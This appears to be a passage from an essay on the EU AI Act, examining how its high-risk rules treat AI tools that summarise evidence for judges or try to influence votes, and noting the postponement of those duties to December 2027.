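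A program that sorts incoming court documents or removes duplicates would easily qualify for the exemption. One that summarises 2,000 pages of evidence for a judge would be a harder case. Summarising requires judging which contradictions between witnesses are too minor to mention, which involves inductive risk even though the task looks preparatory. If the summary omits a contradiction that would have changed the verdict, the program has influenced the outcome. The Act's test is therefore stricter than its reference to preparatory tasks suggests. But developers make the initial assessment of their own systems, and they may not know which omissions will matter.

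The Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. According to the preamble, such tools may support judges but not replace them, and a human must make the final decision. This wording is almost identical to the authority version. Article 6(3) adds a form of the influence version, because a system can be exempt from the high-risk rules only if it doesn't materially affect the judge's decision.

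The Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It leaves out tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics. The developer of a chatbot built to persuade people in the abortion referendum would have to meet the high-risk duties, though the Act would not ban the chatbot for that reason alone. An all-purpose chatbot that answered the woman's question would probably not be covered, even if it influenced her vote, because nobody designed it to do so. Like the American order, the rule depends on what developers intend, so it only partly serves the influence version.

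These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, more than seven months after the first round of France's presidential election on 18 April 2027. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026) reports that regulators in France and elsewhere in Europe are recruiting specialists in digital science and data mining to develop new ways of auditing chatbots.
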